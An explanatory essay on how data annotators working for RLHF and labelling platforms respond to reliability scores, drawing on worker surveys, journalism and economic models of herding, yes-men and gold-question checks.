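# How Annotators Adapt When Reliability Scores Decide Their Work

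## How annotators are scored and what the score decides

Data annotation means attaching labels or judgements to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. An annotator might outline the pedestrians in a street photograph, sort customer messages by topic, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Companies buy this work in bulk from people they never meet, usually through an online platform or a staffing vendor, and the quality varies considerably between annotators. Many requesters (the companies and researchers who order the work) therefore keep a reliability score for each annotator, a running estimate of the quality of their work based on past answers. Requesters use the scores for routing, which means deciding who gets which tasks, how many they get, and how much each answer counts.

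Annotators generally know that they are scored in some such way. If next week's income depends on the score, they have a reason to think about what raises it, which is not always what improves the data.

### The work, and why effort is hard to see

Many ordinary labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bicycle, have a right answer or something close to one. Judging the output of an AI model is less clear-cut. These judgments are used mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard method, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. The model then produces several responses to the same prompt, people rank or compare them, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Finally, they adjust the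 language model until its responses score highly on the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much from its starting point. The human comparisons are called preference data, and the people who supply them are often called raters.

AI models now do some of this judging, but people still do a lot of it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges. Not all of those exchanges were ratings.

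What a requester gets back from all this is a stream of answers. It does not see the reading and thinking behind them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat this as what economists call a principal-agent problem: the annotator chooses how much effort to make, the company cannot observe the choice, and so it has to pay on the strength of something it can observe. In one version of their model the annotator gives a comparison full attention with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. If an attentive person would pick the first response with probability *p*, this annotator picks it with probability

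θ*p* + (1 − θ)/2.

A single answer reveals little about whether an annotator is paying attention. Suppose that in each of twenty comparisons, 70 per cent of attentive people prefer the same response. A fully attentive annotator will side with the majority 14 times on average, and someone flipping a coin will do so ten times. But about a quarter of coin-flippers will side with the majority 12 times or more, and nearly a quarter of attentive annotators will do so 12 times or fewer. A minority answer may also be sincere, whereas a wrong answer in image labelling is at least some evidence of carelessness. The company also cannot judge annotators' care from the quality of the finished model, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the final stages of training mix data from many sources, human and artificial.

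### Where the score comes from

The oldest check on annotators is the gold question, a task whose answer the requester already knows, mixed in with the ordinary ones. Clickworker's 2021 help page *Quality assurance has excluded me from a project. Why?* tells workers that some projects contain such questions and that the company uses only straightforward ones. Gold questions let the requester score annotators against an outside standard. But they are hard to write for subjective work, where the requester must use comparisons so lopsided that no attentive person could get them wrong. And an annotator who can recognise gold questions needs to be careful only on those.

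An agreement score rises when an annotator's answers match those of other annotators on the same tasks, so it doesn't require known answers. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that combines how well annotators agree with colleagues and how well they agree with themselves when they see the same item twice. It recalculates the scores repeatedly until they settle. In a project on the framing of Chinese news, the team used the scores to replace one low-scoring annotator with a high-scoring one, and average agreement rose from 0.396 to 0.465 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the person who disagrees most tends to raise agreement whether that person was careless or saw something the others missed.

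In an audit, a human reviewer replaces the formula, reading and grading a sample of the work or the annotator's written reasons for it. Audits can catch faults that answer keys don't cover, but they take skilled reviewers' time, so most work goes unread, and the score depends partly on the reviewer's own taste.

Statistical models try to estimate everyone's error rates at once from the answers alone. The classic method is one that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data. They suppose that each comparison has a true label (first response better, second better, or a tie) which nobody observes. Each annotator has a table of error rates, the confusion matrix, giving the probability of each answer for each possible truth. The computer then alternates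 between two steps. Holding the error rates fixed, it works out how probable each label is for each comparison:

probability that the truth is *t* ∝ (how common *t* is overall) × (the product, over annotators, of each one's probability of giving the answer they gave if the truth were *t*).

The algorithm then holds those probabilities fixed, recounts how often each annotator gave each answer when the true answer was probably *t*, and updates the error rates. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. An annotator's reliability score is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the possible true answers.

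The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose there are only two labels, equally common. Two annotators who are each right 60 per cent of the time pick the first response, and a third who is right 95 per cent of the time picks the second. The first response gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 and the second gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152, so the probability that the second is better is about 89 per cent, even though the majority picked the first.

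The method's weak point is that the multiplication is valid only if annotators make their mistakes independently. The calculation uses only the annotators' answers and no outside standard, so if most of them enter the output of the same chatbot, the estimated truth moves towards the chatbot's answers and the annotators who copied them are scored as accurate.

### What the score controls

Developers and platforms start sorting annotators before the first paid task. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI screened labellers for InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained model built in 2022, partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent. The stated aim was to align the model to the researchers' preferences, so it made sense to select for agreement with them. Meta tested labellers for its Llama 2 model on their grasp of its guidelines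 and on their reading and writing, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no comparable information in Meta's follow-up work. The platform DataAnnotation gives applicants one attempt at its entry assessment.

The most drastic use of a score after admission is removal. Clickworker automatically excludes people who answer too many test questions wrong. At the translation company Unbabel, workers lose access to paid tasks if their average rating on a sample of tasks falls below the minimum. They then wait thirty days, complete ten new training tasks, and wait for a new evaluation.

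More often, perhaps, the score determines how much work people are offered. DataAnnotation's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises "unlimited work" to those who qualify for long-running projects and do them well, and warns that poor contributions may cost people access to future projects. On Connect, a marketplace for research participants, an account is either in good standing or "Restricted", and people with restricted accounts should expect few projects or none, according to CloudResearch's *Participant Quality Score*. Other companies use the score only to limit access to better work. Kaya Tasks' *If I get a low Accuracy Score, will anything happen?* says that a low score does not reduce a worker's supply of tasks but can keep the worker off more complex projects.

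Companies differ in how much they tell workers about scoring and its consequences. CloudResearch will not say how it evaluates an account or what would restore one. The *Conduct & confidentiality* help centre of HumanSignal, another annotation company, offers contractors an article on what the company measures and which thresholds matter, along with a way to appeal. This difference matters for studying adaptation because people respond to how they think they are scored, and they may be wrong when the rules are secret.

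Finally, a score can decide how much an answer counts. Huang and colleagues weight each rater's vote in proportion to the rater's reliability, then give comparisons with stronger weighted agreement more influence on the model. In their formula, an evenly split comparison keeps a weight of one half, and a unanimous one moves towards a weight of one. A requester can also use reliability estimates in advance to choose whom to ask. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the choice of annotator as part of the experiment's design, alongside the choice of comparison. Weighting applied after the last payment affects annotators' incentives only if they know about it and care, or if the same score also decides their next assignment.

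### A project from 2025

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how a vendor hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for Meta's Community Alignment dataset. They compared chatbot responses in two waves between April and October 2025 and were paid 28 to 90 dollars an hour.

Every annotator began with a training phase of ten tasks, each a conversation of several turns. Attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, made up 9.4 per cent of the tasks in this phase. For example, a request for a school science essay might return one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Annotators who failed twice were removed. They also had to justify their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of more than a thousand conversations. The project handled annotators in groups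 of 500. A group could move on to the main collection only after its members had passed at least 85 per cent of their attention tests and at least 85 per cent of the audited reasons had earned a medium or high grade, so each annotator's progress depended partly on the rest of the group.

In the main phase, the project asked for written justifications for 28 per cent of annotations. It removed annotators who copied and pasted their justifications, repeatedly wrote poor ones, or were suspected of using AI tools to write them. Over the whole project, it dropped more than 350 annotators who had failed several of its checks.

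The described checks do not include agreement with other annotators. That was surely right for this dataset, because its purpose was to record how preferences differ, and the instructions told people to ignore what "the company or others might value". An attention test can show that someone has read the responses, but not that the preference they report is their own.

### Three adaptations, and what resembles them

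Strategic adaptation is any change in effort or answers that an annotator makes because of how the work is scored. Scoring is meant to encourage some of these changes, such as reading more carefully to earn a bonus. The worrying kinds are herding, copying a model and gaming gold questions.

Herding means giving the answer one expects others to give instead of one's own judgement. For example, a rater herds if they prefer the blunter of two responses but choose the polite one because they guess most colleagues will. Agreement scores encourage this most directly. Copying a model means submitting a chatbot's output as one's own judgement or reasoning. This saves effort under almost any score, and may earn credit under an agreement score if enough colleagues consult the same chatbot. Gaming gold questions means working hard only where one expects a check. Raters do this by learning to spot the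 checks or by getting the answers from someone who has already seen them.

Each of these can look the same in the data as something innocent. A rater who misreads a medical claim and picks the wrong response along with everyone else has made an honest error that would have happened under any scoring rule. Tired annotators get worse on hidden gold questions and ordinary tasks alike, whereas someone who is gaming the checks does well on the gold questions and badly on the ordinary tasks. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a system that assigns tasks by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and it reduced errors in simulation. The simulated annotators could tire but, unlike real ones, had no stake in which of them the system picked.

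Anchoring is harder to separate from deliberate copying. A rater who sees a model's suggested answer before deciding may drift towards it without noticing and sincerely defend the result as their own view, while a rater who copies the suggestion has knowingly skipped the judgement. Both give the same answer, so the useful question is whether the rater would have answered differently if the requester had scored the work in another way, or not at all. Long practice makes even that hard to answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences, and a rater who agrees with the guidelines more often after six months may have come to believe in them.

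Annotators may also have no settled opinion for a score to distort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no real view on, or made up a preference on the spot from cues in the wording. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions and did not cancel out. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A requester who treated all of that inconsistency as cheating, and routed work accordingly, would change those verdicts based on a guess about motive.

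## What raters say about working under a score

Requesters have to guess at annotators' motives from the data, but journalists, unions and researchers have asked annotators directly. They asked mostly about pay and conditions, and annotators often brought up scoring because it affects both.

The broadest of these accounts is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and their jobs included rating search results and chatbot answers. The two groups piloted the questionnaire on union members, then posted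 it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to fill it in, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for the whole workforce.

### What they know about the score

The survey asked whether employers clearly stated the metrics for staying in good standing, and 14 per cent of respondents called the metrics completely clear, 50 per cent somewhat unclear and 36 per cent very unclear. The reported answers include nothing between "completely clear" and "somewhat unclear", so a worker with one small doubt would have been in the middle group.

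The interviews suggest that raters often know one piece of the system and have to guess the rest. A Telus rater knew the company graded people weekly on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas knew the accuracy target was 97 per cent but said the guidelines didn't cover the range of AI responses raters had to judge. A contractor at Digitive, which supplies staff to GlobalLogic, never got a clear answer about what the company was collecting or why.

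A 97 per cent target is reasonable for checking whether a date is right, but it may be impossible to meet on matters of taste, because careful raters often disagree. To get near it, they would have to predict the expected answer. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance AI trainers, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company treated subjective projects as if they were objective.

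The same worker, an expert in business, described losing marks to a reviewer who had no expertise in the subject. Managers often discouraged people from appealing and told them to raise their average by doing more good tasks instead. A rater with nine good marks and one bad one would go from an average of 90 per cent to 98 after forty more good marks. But a rater who keeps making the judgement the reviewer disliked may keep losing marks for it. It would be easier to give reviewers what they seem to want, though this is an inference from the incentive, and the worker didn't admit to doing it.

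Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's task marketplace Mechanical Turk, said platforms justify their silence about suspensions as a defence against scammers. She thought this punished honest workers for what dishonest ones did. Workers who don't know what went wrong also can't fix it.

### What they stand to lose

The median respondent earned 15 dollars an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent waited more than eight hours. Only 30 per cent said their employer paid them for that time.

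Vendors had suspended 31 per cent of respondents at some point, and 88 per cent of those suspended received no pay during that time. (The 31 per cent appears as "nearly a quarter" in the study's text, so one of them is a slip.) One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines. The worker emailed support, received what looked like a template reply, and regained access only because a friendly manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension, which is plausible but unconfirmed. For someone on the survey's median pay and hours, three months without work would cost about 5,650 dollars.

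AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than fifty interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. A worker in India earned roughly 20 to 30 dollars for about three days of comparing answers from two AI models. Outlier then suspended the account for an unspecified policy breach, and the worker said the company never paid. Other workers feared the "Empty Queue", the screen they see when there are no tasks. One in Portugal sometimes got an email at one in the morning announcing new tasks that were gone by breakfast.

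Workers can't easily tell why their queue is empty. Their score may have fallen, the client may have ended the project, or too many people may be competing for the same tasks. Dismissal may also have nothing to do with quality. The Nation (2025) reported that hundreds of GlobalLogic workers were laid off in the first months of that year. In a complaint to the US labour board described by Fortune (2025), the Alphabet Workers Union alleged that GlobalLogic fired a rater, Ricardo Levario, for raising concerns about pay.

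Workers respond differently to being scored when their jobs are at risk. One with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company let people go at random, however well they had done their jobs. Someone who believes that has little reason to protect a score. But a Digitive contractor said that during layoffs people worried about how they ranked against their coworkers, and many pushed themselves until they burned out. The effect of a score therefore depends partly on whether workers think a good one will protect their jobs.

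### The clock

Raters talk about time limits at least as much as about quality scores. In the survey, 69 per cent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 per cent skipped tasks or escalated them at least occasionally because of the time limit, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week.

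Those figures come closer than anything else in the testimony to measuring an adaptation, because the workers name the rule that caused it. Skipping a task is more honest than guessing, but it leaves long or difficult tasks to people who read quickly or are more willing to answer without reading everything.

A Telus worker who checked YouTube videos for rule violations said a video might last three hours when the company allowed five minutes. Anyone who took ten minutes instead of skipping was paid for five. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, that works out to $7 an hour. The worker said this led to rushing and made it hard to be accurate.

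Some Outlier projects paid nothing for unfinished work. A former worker described two-hour tasks that required getting an AI model to misbehave. If the model didn't misbehave within that time, the worker earned nothing, which gives people a reason to report doubtful misbehavior as real. The worker complained of the pressure but did not describe doing this.

The Italian outlet IrpiMedia, in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), interviewed a woman it calls Clara, who spent two years on Outlier. Clara said she rushed through each task so that she could start the next before somebody else took it. Outlier released tasks in batches that many workers could see at once, and whoever clicked first got the work. IrpiMedia also summarises a study of Outlier by the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works, based on 35 interviews, which found that an automated system assigns tasks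 using data on workers' performance and behaviour. Both accounts can be true if the system decides who sees a batch and those workers then compete for the tasks. A requester who looked only at Clara's answers might have called her careless and lowered her score, when releasing tasks more slowly might have improved the data more.

### When two raters disagree

A September 2025 Guardian article on GlobalLogic's work for Google bears more directly on herding. When two raters gave the same item different ratings, they had to agree on an answer in a consensus meeting. One rater told the newspaper that in practice the more domineering of the two prevailed.

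Here one rater gave way after both had answered, whereas most herding happens before anyone submits an answer. The damage to the data is similar, because two people who disagreed now appear to agree. If the company keeps only the final ratings, nobody can later tell whether the rater was persuaded by a good argument or pressured by a forceful colleague. Raters who dislike these meetings might also start giving the answer they expect from their partner, though the rater's remark doesn't show that this happened.

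Some of the changed answers were presumably improvements, for example if one rater had missed a false medical claim and the other pointed it out in the meeting. We can't know from a single rater's description how often that happened.

### Chatbots, forbidden and recommended

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, three contractors on OpenAI projects described a ban on using AI for their work. One said people broke it "all the time" and that nothing else got a contractor removed as quickly. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes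 anyone it confirms has used one.

The contractors who review other people's work look for repeated words, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion as signs of AI use. Under their written instructions, they may not use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, or tell colleagues what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Whoever wrote those instructions evidently expected people to adapt to any rule they could see. But the secrecy makes it hard for an innocent person who writes quickly and often uses dashes to answer an accusation, because they don't know what it is based on.

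The contractor with the termination letter blamed tedium. "I just needed a little boost," the contractor told Cox, adding that the work brought no joy. A score may strengthen or weaken the temptation to use AI, but this contractor did not mention one. A handful of interviews cannot establish how common AI use is, so researchers have had to measure it in other ways.

At GlobalLogic, raters were apparently told to use a chatbot when they didn't know something. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater and union member, said in an interview with the media outlet More Perfect Union, quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, that they were to ask Gemini, Google's own model, and move on. The aim was to collect as many ratings as possible, and five minutes with Gemini replaced an hour of research. In late 2024, Google also changed its policy for raters who lacked the expertise for a specialised answer. They had previously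 been able to pass it to someone else, but were now encouraged to rate the parts they understood. Lowering a rater's score for consulting a chatbot under these conditions would penalise them for following instructions.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random without paying attention, or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Liu and colleagues include the random answers in their model as coin flips. Deliberate sabotage is potentially worse, since it pushes the result in the wrong direction, but it can also be easier to correct. If someone picks the worse response nine times out of ten, a statistical model can treat that person's vote as evidence for the other response, provided most of the other annotators are honest. Random votes provide no such evidence. The contractor's stated motive was hostility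 to the work, which a better scoring formula would not obviously change.

### Being watched

Scores are only one way platforms monitor their workers. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). The French complaint alleges that a tracking service on Outlier recorded cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and requires consent. Regulators have not ruled on the complaints.

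*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Outlier's own published notice on screen monitoring. On monitored projects, the company can take a screenshot of a worker's screen about once a minute, which may capture other tabs and private notifications. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. Workers may refuse monitoring, but they then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Scale says the tool does not record the webcam or microphone and that workers switch it on themselves.

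This kind of monitoring probably discourages people from keeping a chatbot open beside the task, but it would not catch someone using a phone. It may also discourage things a requester would want, such as looking up an unfamiliar claim on a website that might look suspicious in a screenshot. The complaints and the notice show that raters have reason to feel watched, but not what they do differently as a result.

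### Who is speaking, and who isn't

These sources are less independent of one another than they may appear. The Alphabet Workers Union helped run the American survey and filed the complaint over Levario's dismissal, and one of its organisers spoke to The Nation. DiPLab co-wrote the Outlier study that IrpiMedia summarises and worked with noyb on the privacy complaints. These groups are campaigning to change the industry, so they have reason to collect its worst stories. Many of the workers are anonymous, often because they have signed non-disclosure agreements or fear retaliation, so their individual stories are hard to check.

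Workers told both AlgorithmWatch and the American researchers about unpaid overruns and unexplained suspensions. The two groups recruited their interviewees separately, so these problems are unlikely to be just a few people's bad luck. The interviews are much weaker evidence that scores distort answers, because hardly anyone in either investigation described changing a particular judgement to protect a score.

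None of the raters quoted in the American study described learning to recognise quality-control tasks, even though at least one knew that such tasks determined a weekly grade. Perhaps they never tried, or never managed it. But a rater who had found a reliable way to spot these tasks would have good reason to keep quiet, because telling an interviewer would risk that advantage and possibly the job.

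## Calculating which answer a score rewards

Raters seldom tell interviewers that they changed an answer to protect a score. A designer can still work out, before using a scoring rule, whether they would gain by doing so. For a single task, the annotator's payoff is

payoff = *w* + *V* × P(keeping access) − *c*

where *w* is the pay for the task, *V* is what future work on the platform is worth to the annotator, P(keeping access) is the chance of still having that work after the requester has scored the answer, and *c* is the cost of the effort, which is mostly time. The formula leaves out any wish to influence the final result, which might tempt people to exaggerate if some answers count for more than others.

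In an invented example, a ten-minute task pays $2.50, or $15 an hour. Access to the work is worth $435, a week's pay at the median wage and hours in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Each mismatch between the annotator's answer and whatever the requester compares it with raises the chance of removal by 2 percentage points. The expected cost of a mismatch is 0.02 × $435 = $8.70, about the pay for three and a half tasks.

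The value of access varies a lot between workers. In the same survey, 45 per cent had no other job, and some of them might need months to replace the income. Another 18 per cent had at least two other jobs and would probably lose less. The 2-percentage-point increase in the chance of removal for each mismatch is a guess, and a high one if the requester scores every task. But the calculation uses only the product of this increase and the value of access. A mismatch would still cost $8.70 if the annotator valued access at ten weeks' pay and each mismatch raised the chance of removal by 0.2 percentage points.

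### Which answer pays

Suppose a rater is comparing two chatbot answers to a question about a medicine. Response A is fluent and sounds confident. Response B is clumsier, but the rater thinks A gives the wrong dose and is 70 per cent sure that B is the right choice. The rater also expects 60 per cent of other raters to miss the error and pick A.

| What the requester compares the answer with | Expected loss from answering A | Expected loss from answering B | Better choice |
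|---|---|---|---|
| A known correct answer | 0.7 × $8.70 = $6.09 | 0.3 × $8.70 = $2.61 | B, by $3.48 |
| One random peer's answer | 0.4 × $8.70 = $3.48 | 0.6 × $8.70 = $5.22 | A, by $1.74 |

A rater scored against a gold question does best by reporting what they believe. If they are scored against a random peer instead, switching to A is worth 0.2 × $8.70 = $1.74, however confident they are in B. Someone who was 99 per cent sure about the dose would gain just as much, as long as they still expected 60 per cent of their peers to choose A.

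In most tasks, though, a rater who finds B better has some reason to think others will too, so the honest answer is also likely to match theirs. Honesty and agreement conflict when raters believe they have noticed something that most people miss, and their honest answers in those cases are often the ones a requester most needs.

Gold questions also make the calculation easier for annotators, because they don't have to guess what others will answer. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a scheme in which a trusted evaluator checks some answers at random and the requester pays a constant amount for the rest. Honest reporting can then be each person's best choice whatever the others do. When a requester scores people only against one another, each person's best answer depends on what they expect the others to say.

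A requester can mix the two methods, scoring each answer by one or the other. If the rater can't tell which method applies to a given task, B is the better choice whenever known answers make up more than a third of the comparisons. This threshold is low because the rater's 70–30 belief about the truth is stronger than the 60–40 belief about peers. If the belief about the truth were 55–45, the threshold would be two-thirds.

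The table implies that a rater who can skip tasks without penalty should skip this one if the requester is certain to score it against a peer. Even the better answer then has an expected loss of $3.48, which is more than the $2.50 the task pays. Raters in the American survey did skip tasks, though they said they did so because they lacked time.

### Whether care pays

Now suppose the rater hasn't read the two responses properly. A glance gives the right answer half the time, and five more minutes would raise that to 70 per cent. At $15 an hour, the extra minutes cost $1.25. If the requester checks 10 per cent of tasks against known answers, the expected gain from reading carefully is

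0.10 × 0.20 × $8.70 ≈ $0.17.

The rater loses about $1.08 by being careful. To make care worthwhile at the same penalty, the requester would have to check about 72 per cent of tasks. At the same check rate, each mismatch would have to cost the rater $62.50, which means raising the chance of removal by more than 14 percentage points. In general, the check rate multiplied by the cost of a mismatch has to reach $6.25, so checking a quarter of tasks with a $25 penalty would also be enough.

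The harsh penalty has a serious drawback, because it would drive out raters who had just been persuaded to take care. Careful raters in this example still get 30 per cent of answers wrong. If they worked 29 hours a week at 15 minutes a task, they would meet about 12 checks, and at 14 points per mismatch they would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of losing their access within that week.

Checks that separate careful raters from careless ones more sharply would be better. If careful raters got 95 per cent of the gold questions right and careless ones got 50 per cent, a check rate of about 32 per cent would be enough at the original penalty. This works only if raters can't tell the gold questions from ordinary tasks.

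Paying raters for the extra time may be cheaper still. The five minutes cost the rater $1.25 because the task pays the same however long it takes. If the requester paid for that time, the rater's only loss would be having to do reading they dislike, and 17 cents might make up for that. But raters might then work slowly to earn more. A rater with no other tasks waiting may also have no better use for the five minutes, though one racing others to the next task certainly does.

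Real annotators can also choose something between a glance and a full reading, so *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the annotator pick any level of quality from zero to one. In the example, each percentage point of accuracy is worth just under a cent, so a minute of reading would have to add about 29 points to cover its cost of 25 cents. All five minutes add only 20 points, so not even the first minute pays for itself. The value of care also depends on how close the annotator is to the pass mark when a scheme uses one instead of a fixed cost per mismatch, as in the golden-question bonus scheme that Liu and colleagues analyse.

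Herding takes much less work than careful reading. If the requester compares 10 per cent of answers with a random peer's, switching from B to A is worth 0.10 × 0.20 × $8.70, the same 17 cents, but takes no time. A score can therefore be far too weak to make careful reading worthwhile but strong enough to reward giving the expected answer, so it may do harm even if it doesn't increase effort.

### Pleasing the reviewer

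Many raters are judged by a human reviewer who has no answer key. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) is the classic economic treatment of this situation. Prendergast argued that when a firm evaluates performance subjectively, workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion, and that this incentive comes from the firm's need to make them work.

*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on the paper, explains the model. A boss wants to estimate some number and has a rough idea of it. An employee can work to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee only by how close their two estimates are. This encourages the employee to work, because the boss's rough idea tends to be near the truth, so finding the truth is a decent way to match the boss. But the employee can also put effort into finding out what the boss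 thinks, which raises the employee's score without giving the boss any new information.

For example, a rater may think a response deserves 3 out of 7, while the reviewer's comments on earlier tasks suggest that the reviewer will give it a 6. The rater will score best by submitting the mark they expect the reviewer to give. The better they can predict the reviewer, the closer that mark will be to 6.

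The assumption that nobody learns the truth fits preference data better than it fits most offices, where bad decisions often show up eventually in lost sales or broken products. The assumption that the employee can learn more than the boss fits some annotation work. It fits the former Outlier worker who was an expert in business and was marked down by a reviewer who wasn't, but not a novice whose reviewer is a doctor, because a novice who tries to guess the doctor's answer will mostly be trying to get it right. And if a company wants its raters to reproduce its own researchers' taste, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, the raters are supposed to conform.

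According to Overcoming Bias, a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the last moment and keep employees from comparing estimates. Annotation companies can only partly follow that advice. They can keep a reviewer's verdict on a task secret, but they have to give raters guidelines and worked examples, which also reveal what reviewers like. The post argues that real bosses make their views obvious because their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Reviewers could have a similar reason to make their preferences easy to guess if a vendor's client compares their marks with raters' answers.

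Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can get both effort and honesty. A platform that removes people below a pass mark is not offering such a contract. Still, their result means that a designer who finds a conflict between effort and honesty should look for a better scoring rule before concluding that the conflict is unavoidable.

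Competition between workers can also produce yes-men. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins (2007) modelled employees competing for promotion and showed that when a supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives later, employees may agree with the supervisor too much. One of their remedies is to have a committee evaluate employees, so that any one supervisor's views matter less. For raters, that could mean drawing a reviewer at random from a varied group, though this wouldn't help much if all the reviewers had learned the same house style.

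Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that defying an instruction can make a worker look talented when only the worker knows how good their information is. An expert rater might disagree for this reason if a reviewer reads the written reasons and is willing to be impressed, but a formula that counts matches gives no credit for disagreeing.

### Protecting a reputation

The task pays $2.50 whichever response the rater picks, so an answer affects the payoff in the formula only through future work. Economists call such incentives career concerns. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used them to explain why managers sometimes copy one another's investments and ignore their own information. The copying wastes information, but it can be rational for a manager who cares about their reputation in the labour market.

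In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Able managers get useful information about the project and the others get noise, but no manager knows which kind they are. The market judges their ability from both decisions and the outcome. In this model, able managers also tend to see the same things and make the same mistakes, so two managers who disagree look less able. A manager who follows the other into a failure can "share the blame", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*.

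Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding generally doesn't require able people to make the same mistakes. Their argument is easy to follow with two raters. Suppose response A comes from a newer model that wins 60 per cent of comparisons, and each rater's own reading is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other's. The first rater picks A. The second rater can see that choice, reads both responses, and thinks B is better. The two readings cancel out, because they are equally reliable:

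- A is better: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126
- B is better: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.084

That leaves a 60 per cent chance that A is better, the same as before anyone read anything. A rater who wants to look accurate will pick A, and would also have picked A after the opposite reading. If the two models had been evenly matched, the second rater would have been at exactly 50 per cent, with no reason to prefer either answer. Scharfstein and Stein needed the shared mistakes only because they limited themselves to a special case of this kind.

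The second rater in this example isn't lying, and A is the better bet. But the answer misleads the requester, who counts two votes for A and believes that two people independently preferred it. The second rater's own reading was evidence for B, and the votes don't record it.

This model applies to annotation where people see earlier answers, for instance in a consensus meeting or when a reviewer opens a task with the first rater's choice already filled in. When annotators can't see each other's answers, the model's sequence doesn't apply, though they may still want to seem competent. Hiding earlier answers until everyone has submitted is an easy precaution, but it would not stop the rater in the medicine example, who only had to guess what others would say.

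### Effort goes where the requester measures

An annotator usually does several things within one task, and the requester can score only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses this kind of work, and its leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests didn't cover.

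In their model, a worker divides attention between activities, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The wage is α*x* + β, where *x* is measured performance, α is the reward for each unit of *x*, and β is fixed pay. Suppose attention *t*₁ goes to something valuable that nobody can measure, and *t*₂ to something that raises *x*. If α is above zero, moving attention from *t*₁ to *t*₂ earns the worker more without adding to the burden, so a self-interested worker moves all of it. If the whole job is worthless when *t*₁ is zero, the employer does best to set α to zero and pay a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the employer can measure *x* perfectly.

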